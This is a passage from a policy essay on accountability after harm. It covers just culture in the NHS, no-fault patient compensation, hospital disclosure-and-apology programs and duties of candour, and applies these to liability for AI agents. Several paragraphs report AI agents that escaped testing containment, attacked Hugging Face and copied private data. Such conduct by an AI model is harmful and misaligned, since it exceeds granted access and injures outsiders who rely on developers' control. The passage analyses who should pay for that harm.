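- Requests for face-to-face counselling rose from an average of 283 a year to 378.
- Salary costs fell by about £4 million a year, and legal and termination costs by about £1 million. The study credited half of this to the new culture, or roughly £2.5 million.

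The evidence is encouraging but thin. Suspensions fell partly because the trust had decided to suspend fewer people. The rise in reporting covers years before the change as well as after it, and the researchers assumed the true number of incidents stayed about the same. They also assumed the one-half share of the savings and had no comparable trust to check it against. Most of the people they interviewed were managers. Two of the five authors worked for Mersey Care, and Dekker was evaluating his own idea.

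In a summary published by NHS England (2019), Mersey Care reported a 54% fall in disciplinary investigations over two years, while its workforce more than doubled. The trust put its savings from suspensions and cover for absent staff at £1.7 million. Kaur and colleagues estimated the saving from paid suspensions at only about £50,000 a year, so the two calculations must have counted different things. A later account from NHS England (2021) describes the change as incomplete, with more enthusiasm in some parts of the trust than in others.

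The study's largest gap is the lack of data from patients and their families, the people the first question is supposed to put first. It still lists "emotional healing of those affected by the incident" among the goals already achieved. Mersey Care is reasonable evidence that an organisation can discipline far fewer staff without obvious damage, but almost no evidence that the people it harmed were better off.

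### Paying without proof of fault

New Zealand, Sweden and Denmark go further and legally separate compensation from fault. Their schemes refute premise 1 most directly, because they have paid injured patients for decades.

New Zealand's scheme began in 1974 and covers nearly every kind of accident. An injured person applies to a public body, the Accident Compensation Corporation, which pays for treatment and up to 80% of lost earnings. In return, the law bars most lawsuits for compensation. A patient qualifies if treatment caused an injury that was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of that treatment. A surgical scar does not qualify, but accidental nerve damage during surgery probably does. A treatment's failure to work does not qualify by itself.

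Swedish and Danish patients are generally compensated only if an assessor finds that an experienced specialist in the field would have avoided the injury. This avoidability test is easier to meet than negligence, because it compares the care with that of a very good doctor instead of an acceptable one, and in some cases the assessor may use hindsight. Denmark also pays for some unavoidable injuries, if they are so rare and severe that a patient should not have to bear them. The term "no-fault" is slightly misleading, because the test still compares care with a standard, but the assessor does not have to decide that any particular person fell short of it.

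All three countries handle discipline separately from compensation. In New Zealand, a Health and Disability Commissioner investigates complaints about care, and Sweden and Denmark have their own supervisory and disciplinary bodies. New Zealand learned to separate the two functions partly from its own mistake. Until 2005, one of the main ways for an injured patient to qualify for compensation was to show "medical error", meaning that a health professional had failed to take reasonable care. The corporation also had to report such findings to the professional authorities. Doctors therefore had reason to resist claims that would cost them nothing financially, and the supposedly no-fault scheme still produced findings of fault against individuals. Parliament replaced the test with the present one. The corporation still alerts the authorities when it sees a risk of harm to the public, but it can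 pay without finding fault.

Such schemes cost less to run than litigation. *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert and colleagues, 2006) found that for every dollar American claimants received, the system spent another 54 cents on lawyers, experts and other administration. *Administrative Compensation for Medical Injuries* (Mello, Kachalia and Studdert, 2011) concluded that the three foreign schemes had kept liability costs down while giving more injured patients access to compensation. Patients can apply without a lawyer. The schemes pay less per person than a successful American lawsuit might, and they can afford to cover more people because public health care and sick pay already meet much of the cost of an injury. A country without those services would have to spend more.

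The main objection to no-fault payment is that it weakens deterrence. If a hospital pays the same whether it injures ten patients or a hundred, it has less financial reason to prevent injuries. The strength of this objection depends on who funds the scheme. In New Zealand the money comes from levies and general taxation, so a hospital's safety record barely affects what it pays. Sweden's regional governments run most hospitals and own the insurer that compensates their patients, so they collectively bear the cost of injuries.

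It is also unclear how much liability deters harm. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, a 2020 review by Mello and colleagues, found that most American studies detected no link between the risk of being sued and the quality of care. But *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that patient safety gradually worsened in five states after they capped damages. Neither paper tested a no-fault scheme, and doctors also have non-financial reasons to avoid hurting patients.

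The objection is probably stronger for AI. A developer decides how much to spend on containing its agents, faces pressure from competitors to move quickly, and may never meet the people it harms. A scheme funded by a flat levy would let careless developers pass their costs to careful ones. A levy that rose with each developer's record of incidents would keep most of the incentive to prevent harm without requiring victims to prove negligence. But it would also give developers a reason to hide incidents, so the scheme would need an independent way to detect them.

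### When a settlement follows a doctor

In the United States, compensating a patient can attach blame to an individual doctor even when the hospital pays. Congress created the National Practitioner Data Bank in 1986, partly to stop incompetent doctors from starting afresh in another state. Since 1990, an insurer or hospital that pays to settle a written malpractice claim on a doctor's behalf has had to report the doctor by name, however small the sum. Hospitals must check the Data Bank when a doctor applies to work there and every two years afterwards. The public cannot look up individual doctors.

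Under the same law, nobody may treat a settlement as proof of malpractice. But a doctor's future employers may see the report, so the doctor has a reason to oppose even a small payment to a patient who deserves one. Here premise 1 is close to true in practice, because the patient can get the money only through a process that singles out an individual.

The hospital can avoid this by paying in its own name. If the written claim and the settlement both concern only the hospital, it has made no payment on a doctor's behalf and has nothing to report. It also does not have to report a payment it offers before anyone demands one in writing, which matters for hospitals that approach patients first. Critics call the practice a "corporate shield" because a hospital could use it to hide a doctor who repeatedly injures patients. The worry is fair, but a settlement is a poor warning sign because it may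 reflect the cost of a trial more than the quality of the care. A hospital that pays in its own name can still report a dangerous doctor to the licensing board.

AI companies start with an advantage in taking responsibility without blaming their staff. No register records the engineers whose work led to a settlement, so a company can compensate an outsider without harming any engineer's career, unless the company itself chooses to penalise them.

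### Who is liable when the actor is a model

An AI agent complicates this because the most obvious cause of the harm is not a person. A model cannot own money or pay damages, and the law does not treat it as an employee. If no staff member was careless, there may be no negligence for which the employer is liable.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer had relied on wrong information about bereavement fares from the airline's chatbot. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and it did not look for an employee to blame. The case involved little money and does not bind other courts, but it shows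 how easily an existing type of legal claim against an organisation can cover a machine's mistake.

Responsibility is harder to assign when one company trains the model and another gives it instructions and access, because both affect what it does. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that American courts have few precedents on which of them should pay, or on how careful a developer has to be. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nevertheless prefers existing liability law to new rules. The Hugging Face attack is simpler in this respect because OpenAI both developed and ran the agents.

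Some politicians think companies benefit from the confusion. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, complained that AI executives say their product is out of control and then immediately deny responsibility for it, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Nguyen and colleagues had already warned that the word "rogue" can obscure management's decisions. An agent can reach the internet only because people gave it a route or failed to close one. Describing the result as an escape leaves out those people, as well as whoever decided how closely to monitor the agent and whether to continue after a warning.

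The reply is that system causes are real, and that looking for a guilty engineer would hide them just as badly. Each group of OpenAI responders who found warning signs before the Hugging Face attack seems to have seen only part of the problem. Firing the on-call employee who advised that the test did not need to stop would not have changed the test environment.

Both sides have a point, and they disagree less than they appear to, because the charge is mainly against companies and their leaders, while the reply is mainly meant to protect junior staff. A review can explain why the on-call advice seemed sensible at the time and also record who approved the monitoring budget and who allowed testing to resume on 7 July. A blameless review becomes an evasion when it concludes only that "the model behaved unexpectedly" and leaves out the decisions that exposed outsiders to the model.

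A company can trace those decisions more easily if it has assigned them beforehand. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers define who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must also give these people adequate resources and promote a healthy risk culture. Assigning these roles resembles asking Dekker's third question before anyone is hurt. A company could also use its list of responsible managers to decide whom to punish, so it would need to apply its just-culture tests to them as well.

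American proposals differ in how much they depend on fault. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested to the senators that victims of an AI agent's cyberattack should be able to sue its developer and the business using it under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That federal hacking law already allows some lawsuits, but it mainly covers intentional break-ins, and a developer can usually say it didn't intend one. For death or serious physical injury connected with such an attack, Ohm recommended strict liability, under which the victim would not have to prove carelessness.

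Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy also plan an AI Agent Accountability Act, with civil and criminal penalties for developers whose agents hack others. Staff could still speak fairly freely in reviews if the criminal penalties applied only to companies, but applying them to individual engineers would bring back the conflict with blameless learning in its most severe form.

### The new European rule on defective products

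The European Union has chosen strict liability for some of this harm. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a law from 1985. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

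The directive leaves little room for a "rogue agent" defence. According to its preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". No contract, including the company's terms of service, can limit its liability to the injured person. The company does have a defence if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. An AI developer might try this defence after an unprecedented failure, but it would have trouble if its staff had already seen agents do something similar.

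The rule covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, and national parliaments have to write it into their own laws. Many are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a summary from about August, lists only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished, with drafts in twelve other countries. Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) reports that the German parliament passed its law in October. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December. The delay matters because a private claimant generally cannot enforce a directive against a company until it is in national law.

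The laws will also vary somewhat between countries. Reed Smith notes that Finland will not allow the defence based on the state of scientific knowledge, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make it easier for claimants to get help when their case is difficult to prove.

The more serious limitation is that the directive gives only people, not companies, a right to compensation, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. If an agent deletes someone's family photographs, the developer may have to pay to restore them. The directive does not cover files that the person also uses for work, even occasionally. It also excludes property used only for work, invasions of privacy, and purely financial losses.

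This last exclusion could affect many users of AI agents. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses. Someone whose agent sends money to the wrong account has lost only money, so they cannot claim under the directive, though a claim under contract or negligence law might succeed.

Most of the outsiders harmed in 2026 would have got nothing from the directive either, even if it had already applied, because it compensates only individuals, and Hugging Face and the Australian government are organisations. Individual users whose private data the agents copied lost privacy, for which European data protection law offers a separate claim. The directive is best suited to defective products that injure consumers, while the agent incidents so far have mostly been intrusions into organisations'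 computers.

A developer may also escape liability if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. This defence could matter a great deal because many of the known incidents happened during testing. Whether it succeeds may depend on where the test took place. The directive counts a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer, and "putting into service" includes the first commercial use of an unsold product within the European Union. A court might therefore hold a developer liable for an experimental agent that it used in Europe, but seems unlikely to do so for one that ran only on the developer's computers in California, even if the victim was in Paris.

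European politicians have noticed the gap. In October, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament wanted a new liability act, which one of them said should cover testing and development. Centre-right members replied that Europe already has enough rules in its AI Act. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI policy, said that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when large companies run harmful experiments. Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks unaided.

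The Socialists want to bring back an AI liability directive that the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025. It would have made it easier for businesses and individuals to show that a developer's fault caused the harm, but they would still have had to establish the fault. A company in Hugging Face's position could have relied on the developer's failings as an organisation, without naming an engineer, but it would have needed evidence of what the developer's staff knew and decided.

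## How hospitals disclose, apologise and pay, and what it did to claims

A claimant who has to prove what an organisation's staff knew and decided is at a disadvantage, because the organisation holds the evidence. Injured patients have long had this problem. *Reassessing the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims* (LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz, 2023) describes a common American practice that liability experts call "Deny, Delay, and Defend". After a patient suffers unexpected harm, defence lawyers advise the doctor not to discuss it with colleagues, the hospital or the patient's family.

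Until 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals took a traditional approach to claims. They typically gave each new claim to a defence lawyer, and a committee eventually advised whether to settle or go to trial (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010, *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation...*). When a hospital's process starts with a claim, a patient who never makes one may never learn that anyone made a mistake.

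Fear of lawsuits encourages this silence, but the habit is older. *Promoting quality improvement*, a law paper from December 2025, cites historical research by Kelly and Quick, who found that doctors were reluctant to tell patients about harm long before modern liability law. The profession generally favoured candour among doctors, because they could learn from one another's mistakes, but it did not agree that doctors should be as candid with patients. Software companies have a similar habit when they share postmortems with all their engineers but not with customers.

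### How a program handles a case

Under a communication-and-resolution program (CRP), a hospital tells patients about harm, investigates it, apologises, and offers payment where care was substandard, all without waiting for a claim. The University of Illinois's hospital system adopted one in 2006 and called it the Seven Pillars. The National Academy of Medicine (2015) describes how the hospital handled the death of Michelle Malizzo Ballog. Staff suspected that an error during her surgery had killed her. They investigated, told her family what they had found, apologised, and paid a settlement for her young children. The hospital also changed its anaesthesia procedures to prevent a repeat.

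Most programs take a case through similar steps, though the details differ. Patient Safety Solutions' *More Support for Communication and Resolution Programs* (2018) describes most of these steps at Erlanger Health System in Chattanooga, Tennessee.

1. *Report.* Somebody alerts the hospital to the harm. In Michigan this may be an employee, the patient, a relative or the patient's lawyer.
2. *First conversation.* The patient and relatives describe what happened and how it has affected them. Hospital staff mainly listen, and explain what will happen next. The patient may bring a lawyer.
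3. *Investigation.* The hospital uses its ordinary incident review. Between a week and a month after the first meeting, staff share everything they have found that is not legally privileged, and try to reconcile it with the patient's version.
4. *Judgement on the care.* The hospital decides whether its care fell below the standard and caused the injury.
5. *Offer or refusal.* If the care was substandard, the hospital admits the error and apologises. A patient who wants money submits a breakdown of the amount, and a committee decides what to offer. If the care was acceptable, staff explain why they think so and decline to pay.
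6. *Safety changes.* Staff explain what the hospital is changing and how this should prevent a repeat. Where the patient has asked for compensation, they do so at a third meeting, within 90 days of first contact.

A patient who rejects the hospital's answer may be able to go to mediation, and can still bring a legal claim.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality has packaged this approach as a toolkit called CANDOR (Communication and Optimal Resolution). Healthcare Risk Management's *Communication-and-resolution Programs Could Be Improved* (2018) reports that under CANDOR, trained staff should act within an hour of an event and the hospital should finish its investigation within two months. MedStar Health, a Maryland company that uses the toolkit in ten hospitals, sends separate teams to establish the facts, talk to the family and look after the staff involved. It trains its investigators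 to interview people without looking for someone to punish.

CRPs are not no-fault schemes, because payment depends on the judgement in the fourth step. Erlanger found no medical error in 65% of the events it investigated, and paid compensation in only 1% of those. The hospital is judging its own care, so a patient who is refused payment has to decide whether to trust its judgement.

### Why disclosure might multiply claims

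Most patients injured by medical error never make a claim. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined 1984 records from New York hospitals, estimated that under 2% of patients injured by negligence made one. Many of the others presumably don't know that an error caused their injury. A hospital that tells them gives them a reason to claim and some of the evidence they would need.

*Disclosure of medical injury to patients* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2007) modelled how disclosure would affect litigation. Some advocates of openness had predicted that litigation would fall, but the model gave this little support. Studdert and colleagues thought the pressing question was how much it would grow.

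A hypothetical example shows why they were pessimistic. Suppose that errors injure 100 patients in a year, and that 5 of them would claim if the hospital said nothing. The hospital instead tells all 100, and 3 of those 5 decide not to claim. If 3 of the other 95 claim after hearing about the error, the hospital still receives 5 claims. If 10% of the 95 claim, it receives about 12, more than twice the original number.

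In general, let *c* be the share of injured patients who would claim anyway, and *d* the share of those whom disclosure dissuades. The number of claims rises once the share of the other patients who decide to claim exceeds

*p* = *cd* / (1 − *c*).

In the example *c* is 0.05 and *d* is 0.6, so *p* is about 0.03. Even if disclosure dissuaded everyone who would otherwise have claimed, *p* would be only about 0.05. When fewer patients would claim without disclosure, there are fewer claims for disclosure to prevent and more patients whom it could prompt to claim.

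However, a hospital's total cost depends on the average cost per claim as well as the number of claims. A hospital that received ten claims instead of five would pay no more in total if it settled them early and cheaply enough to cut the average cost, including legal fees, from $200,000 to $100,000.

Patients would also see a rise in claims differently, because in the example silence leaves 95 people without compensation for injuries that errors caused. If the pessimists are right, part of what hospitals save by keeping quiet is money they owe. That may explain why a finance director would oppose disclosure, but it is a poor reason to keep the truth from patients.

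### Hospitals before and after disclosure

The Veterans Affairs hospital in Lexington, Kentucky, adopted a policy of full disclosure in 1987, when Steve Kraman was its chief of staff. Kraman and Hamm (1999) called the policy "extreme honesty" in *Risk management*. According to an article from the trade publisher Relias Media, the hospital had 88 claims from 1990 to 1996 and paid an average of $15,622, or about $1.4 million in total. California Healthline's *Medical Mistakes* reports that the researchers found only six of 35 similar veterans' hospitals paid less in total.

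The result is encouraging, but Kraman told Proto (2007) that it was impossible to know how much of the difference was due to the policy rather than luck. Published comparisons also vary. Relias Media gives an average of $98,000 per claim for veterans' hospitals without such a policy, while Proto gives $205,000 for settlements across the veterans' system and $720,000 for court judgments. A low average can also mislead, because a hospital that seeks out patients with minor injuries will make many small payments. Veterans' hospitals are also unusual because their patients sue the federal government, before a judge without a jury.

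Michigan's results come from a more typical hospital system, and Kachalia and colleagues report them in much more detail. From July 2001, the university's hospitals admitted fault and offered compensation when an investigation found an error. Otherwise, they explained their reasons and contested the claim. The study compared claims from before that date with claims from February 2003, when the program was fully in place, to September 2007. Lawsuits per patient treated fell by 65%. Claims that never became lawsuits fell by less, and that drop could have been due to chance.

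In the Michigan figures, an offer that the hospital initiated counts as a claim, even if the patient asked for nothing. This makes the overall fall more impressive, because volunteering payments raises the count. The hospital did not record which claims it had initiated, so nobody can tell how many patients came forward because of what staff had told them.

The study has no comparison hospitals. In 1994 Michigan capped some damages and made malpractice suits harder to bring, and claims were falling across the state in the later years of the study. In the program's favour, the hospital's claim rate was flat from 1995 to 2001 and began to fall only after the program began. Its costs from 2003 to 2008 were also about 39% below what its own actuaries had forecast. But a forecast based on past experience can miss wider legal changes, so it only partly makes up for the lack of a comparison group.

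Michigan also had the advantage that the university employs nearly all the doctors and owns the company that insures them, so it can admit an error and pay for it in its own name. Many American hospitals can't, because their doctors are independent and have separate insurers who may object.

Doctors at the Erlanger hospital system are not employees and buy their own liability insurance, according to Insurance Journal (2018). Erlanger's program began in January 2009, and LeCraw's team studied the years 2004 to 2015. The table compares Erlanger's results with Michigan's.

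| Measure | Michigan | Erlanger |
|---|---|---|
| New claims | From 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 visits and discharges | From 1.07 to 0.36 per 1,000 admissions |
| Median time to resolve a claim | From about 16 months to 11 | From 17 months to 8 |
| Total liability costs | From $18.91 to $7.78 per $1,000 of revenue | From $61,430 to $34,851 per 1,000 admissions |

Erlanger's results suggest that a CRP can work even when hospital staff and doctors don't all share the same employer and insurer, although the hospital can answer only for its own role in an injury unless the doctor agrees to join. If a patient makes a separate claim against the doctor, the doctor's insurer may bear the cost, and it may not appear in the hospital's accounts.

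The study also cannot separate the effect of the program from the effects of new state laws, because it compares Erlanger with its own past. In October 2008, three months before the program started, Tennessee began requiring malpractice claimants to give advance notice and to file a certificate that an expert supported their case. The state capped some damages in 2011.

Results at the University of Illinois were similar to Erlanger's. Lambert, Centomani, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *The "Seven Pillars" response to patient safety incidents*, examined records from 2002 to 2014 and found that the number of claims halved. Legal fees, settlement amounts and the total cost per claim also fell. They tested for a change in the trend, not just in the averages, which helps to rule out a decline that was already under way. But this was again one hospital system with no comparison group.

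### The dispute over Massachusetts

Mello, Kachalia and colleagues (2017) followed individual cases in *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism*. They found that 91% of the events that entered the program did not qualify for compensation. When the hospitals paid, the median payment was $75,000. According to Stanford Health Policy's *In patient injury cases, revealing facts & offering apology...*, the study covered 989 events from 2013 to 2015, and only 5% of them, about 50, led to a claim or lawsuit.

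The hospitals discussed nearly a thousand events with patients and received about 50 claims. That 5% is reassuring because it limits how many claims disclosure could have prompted. It does not show that disclosure reduced claims, because nobody knows how many of those patients would have claimed if the hospitals had said nothing. Patients injured late in the period may also still have had time to sue.

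In *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs*, Kachalia, Sands and colleagues (2018) compared four of the Massachusetts hospitals with matched hospitals that had no program. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four. Other outcomes did not change significantly, and trends worsened at none of the four.

LeCraw and colleagues reanalysed the published tables and rejected these conclusions. They concentrated on one large teaching hospital and first objected to the choice of comparison hospitals. Compensation costs at the teaching hospital were already falling before the CRP started, while those at the comparison hospitals were roughly flat. The comparison hospitals were therefore a poor guide to what would have happened at the teaching hospital without the CRP.

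They also found a statistical mistake. Kachalia's team had seen a significant improvement at the teaching hospital and no significant change at the comparison hospitals, and had treated this as evidence that the two differed. But a change that is not statistically significant may still be real. On the study's scale, the trend in defence costs improved by 0.131 at the teaching hospital and by 0.058 at the comparison hospitals. The difference of 0.073 has a standard error of 0.064, so it could easily have arisen by chance.

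The most worrying objection is that compensation costs at the teaching hospital roughly tripled relative to the comparison hospitals as soon as the program began. In the critics' reconstruction, costs then declined, but for the next four and a half years they remained at least twice as high as they would have been without the program. Both sides could be right about the direction of the trend, because costs can fall every year after an initial jump.

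If the jump was real, it is the best evidence for premise 2 in these studies. It might mean that disclosure brought in expensive claims, or that the hospital began paying sooner or compensated people who would otherwise have received nothing. The critics did not have the underlying data and had to guess at some of the statistical uncertainty. They do not oppose CRPs and think there is better evidence for them elsewhere, but their own Tennessee study compares one hospital system with its own past, which is a weaker design than the one they criticise.

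Yitshak-Sade, Kachalia and colleagues argued in *Reply to LeCraw, Montanera, and Mroz on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (2023) that the critics' method was wrong for the question and produced inaccurate results. LeCraw and colleagues responded with *A Rejoinder on the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program* (2023) and welcomed a statement from the other side that the 2018 study had not been intended as a causal analysis. If that study does not show what the program caused, even with matched comparison hospitals, then the simple before-and-after studies don't show it either.

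### Why the predicted surge did not appear

Apart from the disputed jump in Massachusetts, none of these hospitals seems to have had the growth in litigation that Studdert's team expected. *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims against doctors*, a 2024 review, covered five studies of CRPs, a category that in this review included apology laws. Three found fewer claims and lower costs, and one had mixed results.

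Part of the explanation is that many patients in a CRP have no valid claim. The hospital may be telling them that their injury was a known complication and that nobody made a mistake, which gives them less reason to sue. Others have a valid claim but don't want money. At Erlanger, 43% of events in which an error injured someone ended with an apology alone.

A less comfortable explanation is that hospitals do not tell everyone. The pessimistic calculation assumes that all 100 injured patients learn about the error. If staff mostly tell patients who have already complained, disclosure can calm those patients without alerting many others. Claims would then fall, but that would not test the calculation's prediction.

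The number of paid claims at Michigan fell from about 53 a year to 32, although a hospital that finds its own errors and offers to pay for them might be expected to compensate more people than before. The fall gives some reason to suspect that staff did not disclose every error, a doubt that Kachalia and colleagues acknowledge. They also suggest innocent explanations. Safer care may have left fewer people to compensate, some patients may have been satisfied with honesty, and the hospital had stopped paying to get rid of weak claims. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need an independent count of patients injured by error and of how many of them the hospital told.

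The hospitals in these studies were also volunteers whose leaders believed in disclosure. A hospital where costs rose would have had less reason to publish its results.

Premise 2 is wrong if it means that openness always brings more claims, because several large hospital systems have disclosed errors and offered compensation for years while claims fell. None of these studies shows that a hospital told every injured patient, so a hospital that did could still face more claims.

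The results also depend on hospitals offering compensation. Mello and colleagues limited their conclusion to hospitals that keep their commitment to offer it proactively, and Kachalia and colleagues warned that the Michigan findings may not apply to hospitals that disclose errors without offering to pay. Such a hospital could easily be sued over an error it has admitted, because a patient with large medical bills would have no other way to recover the money.

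Thomas Gallagher told UW Medicine that many recent verdicts of more than $100 million came from juries who thought a rich hospital "couldn't be bothered" to explain and apologise. Gallagher has an interest in the argument, because he works with a centre that advises hospitals on responding to harm. But if juries punish silence severely in the few cases that reach them, a hospital that says nothing might face fewer lawsuits and still pay more, which a count of claims would miss.

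### What patients thought of the programs

Claims data cannot show whether patients got what they needed. Jennifer Moore and colleagues interviewed 30 patients and family members at three American hospitals with communication-and-resolution programmes (CRPs). Healthcare Risk Management reports that 18 of the 30 described the experience as positive overall, and that people were most satisfied when staff were empathetic and did not treat them as opponents. Sixteen considered their compensation adequate, and 17 thought the hospital had not been proactive enough in offering it.

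The hospitals did worst at showing what they had changed. Patients and families strongly wanted to know what the hospital had done to prevent a repeat, but 24 of the 30 had heard nothing about it. Some of those hospitals may have made improvements without telling them.

Moore's interviews with thirty people from three hospitals show that a hospital can follow the procedure and still leave people dissatisfied, though so small a sample cannot represent every program. Staff sometimes thought they had done everything correctly when the family disagreed. Some hospitals gave patients too little time to discuss things that mattered to them but had no clinical relevance. Others bargained adversarially over compensation or sent the wrong person to make the first approach. Moore recommends contacting patients some months later to ask how the process went, and again on the anniversary of the event.

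She also suggests replacing the word "resolution" with "reconciliation". *Measuring how healthcare organizations respond after patients experience harm*, a 2025 paper, explains that some people who experience such harm never feel it is resolved. A hospital may close its file when the patient signs a settlement, but the injury can last for decades.

### Whether the offers are fair

Kraman now criticises the movement he helped to start. He told Relias Media that some hospitals now use apologies mainly to save money, and that patients "become very malleable" when staff treat them kindly. The hospital knows more than the patient about the injury, the likely cost of future care and what a court might award. A patient might be pleased with a settlement and discover years later that it does not cover the cost of a disability.

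At Lexington, Kraman saw patients who were so impressed by the apology that they refused compensation they were due, and the hospital's lawyers had to persuade them to take it. This makes Erlanger's figure of 43% harder to interpret. Some of the patients it counts probably had minor injuries and wanted only an apology, while others may have been too grateful or too poorly informed to ask for money. Erlanger pays when a patient requests compensation, so a patient who does not know to ask could receive nothing.

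The payments in Massachusetts raise a similar question about fairness. Michelle Mello, who led that study, noted that patients who won malpractice lawsuits nationally in 2015 received a median of about $225,000, three times the $75,000 that patients in the program received. The two figures are not directly comparable, because people tend to sue over more serious injuries and the national figure leaves out those who lost. American lawyers also commonly keep a third of what they win, which would reduce $225,000 to $150,000. A patient with an even chance of winning that amount could expect $75,000 on average, after a longer wait. The smaller payments alone therefore do not show that the offers were unfair, though they may have been.

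A lawyer is the most direct protection for patients. Lexington always advised them to hire one when compensation came up. Richard Boothman, who ran Michigan's program, told Relias Media that his hospitals insist on a lawyer when the patient is a child or the sum is large, and that he keeps a list of firms the hospital has worked with constructively. He thinks it disrespectful to insist in every case, because some patients would sensibly prefer to keep the third of the settlement a lawyer would take. Kraman has settled with patients who declined to hire a lawyer, but it made him uneasy.

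Boothman's objection is weaker if the lawyer charges less. According to Kachalia and colleagues, many patients' lawyers in Michigan accept an hourly fee when the hospital has already admitted the error, because they no longer have to prove it. A hospital could also pay for a few hours of independent advice. It would be better for the patient to choose the lawyer, since a firm on a hospital's list may want to stay on it.

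The process seems to work even when lawyers are involved. They took part in 60% of the events at Erlanger, where claims still fell, and 35 of the 40 patients, relatives and staff whom Moore's team asked found it helpful to include the patient's lawyer. Boothman says that Michigan has paid people who had missed the legal deadline for suing, which a hospital interested only in reducing its costs would have no reason to do.

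Confidentiality clauses can also make a settlement favour the hospital. If the patient has to keep everything secret, other patients cannot learn about the danger or find out how much was paid for a similar injury. A fairer clause would cover only the amount and leave the patient free to describe what happened and speak to regulators. Hospitals have a reasonable argument for keeping amounts private, because the next claimant could treat a published payment as a minimum, but that argument doesn't apply to the facts of the injury.

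### A legal duty of candour

American hospitals can still choose whether to run a CRP. Benjamin and Gallagher report that Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, recently began requiring hospitals to declare whether they have an evidence-based one and whether they measure its progress. A hospital without a program can comply by saying it has none.

England went further in November 2014, after a public inquiry into poor care at Stafford Hospital, by placing a statutory duty of candour on National Health Service organisations. The duty applies when an unintended or unexpected incident causes death, serious or moderate harm, or prolonged psychological harm. As soon as reasonably practicable, the organisation must tell the patient or family in person, give a truthful account of what it knows, explain what further enquiries it will make, and apologise. It must then put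 this in writing. The duty falls on the organisation, so a hospital can fulfil it without naming or disciplining anyone.

Failing to notify the patient is a criminal offence, though the penalties are small. In the first prosecution, in 2020, a court fined University Hospitals Plymouth NHS Trust £1,600 and ordered it to pay nearly £11,000 in costs. The trust had taken too long to explain and apologise after a 91-year-old woman died following an endoscopy. A fine of that size would not deter a large hospital, although the publicity might.

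The duty guarantees some of what a CRP provides, but not an offer of compensation. An English patient who wants money usually has to bring a separate negligence claim. It is hard to tell from England what happens when hospitals disclose without offering payment, because the duty took effect at every NHS trust on the same day, leaving no unaffected English trusts for comparison. A researcher who compared claims from before and after 2014 would face much the same difficulty as in Michigan.

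The Australian state of Victoria also has a statutory duty. Benjamin and Gallagher cite research by Harrison and colleagues, who found that the duty made hospitals' responses to harm more reliable but that its rigid requirements were hard to apply to complicated cases. Benjamin and Gallagher worry that a legal mandate can lead hospitals to do only what the rules require instead of treating honesty as part of patient care. Patients may well be able to tell when a hospital apologises only because the law requires it. But a voluntary program does nothing for patients at hospitals that choose not to have one, and those patients may be the least likely to hear the truth.

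## Apologies and the laws that protect them

Communication-and-resolution programs combine an apology with an investigation, an explanation and often money, so their claims records cannot isolate the effect of the apology. According to Premise 2, apologising brings claims, just as disclosure does. Many defence lawyers believe this and advise their clients not to apologise. Most American states have responded with apology statutes, which limit how a claimant can use an apology in court.

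### What a court may hear

Courts usually exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that what it says is true. American courts make an exception for a party's own words, so a patient suing a surgeon can tell the jury that the surgeon said, "I cut the wrong nerve." Jennifer Robbennolt, a psychologist and law professor, explains in *Apologies and Settlement* (2009) that other rules protect some apologies, such as those made in settlement talks. Those rules do not protect an apology made at the bedside.

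Doctors have some reason to worry that an apology will be used against them. *When An Apology Implicates A Doctor* describes a Malaysian case in which a doctor accidentally perforated a patient's uterus during a planned procedure, and she needed a hysterectomy. He told her what had happened and apologised. The court found him negligent, and his apology was central to its decision.

An apology statute keeps certain words from counting as evidence of fault, but it does not block the claim. The patient still knows what the doctor admitted and can prove the same facts from records or witnesses.

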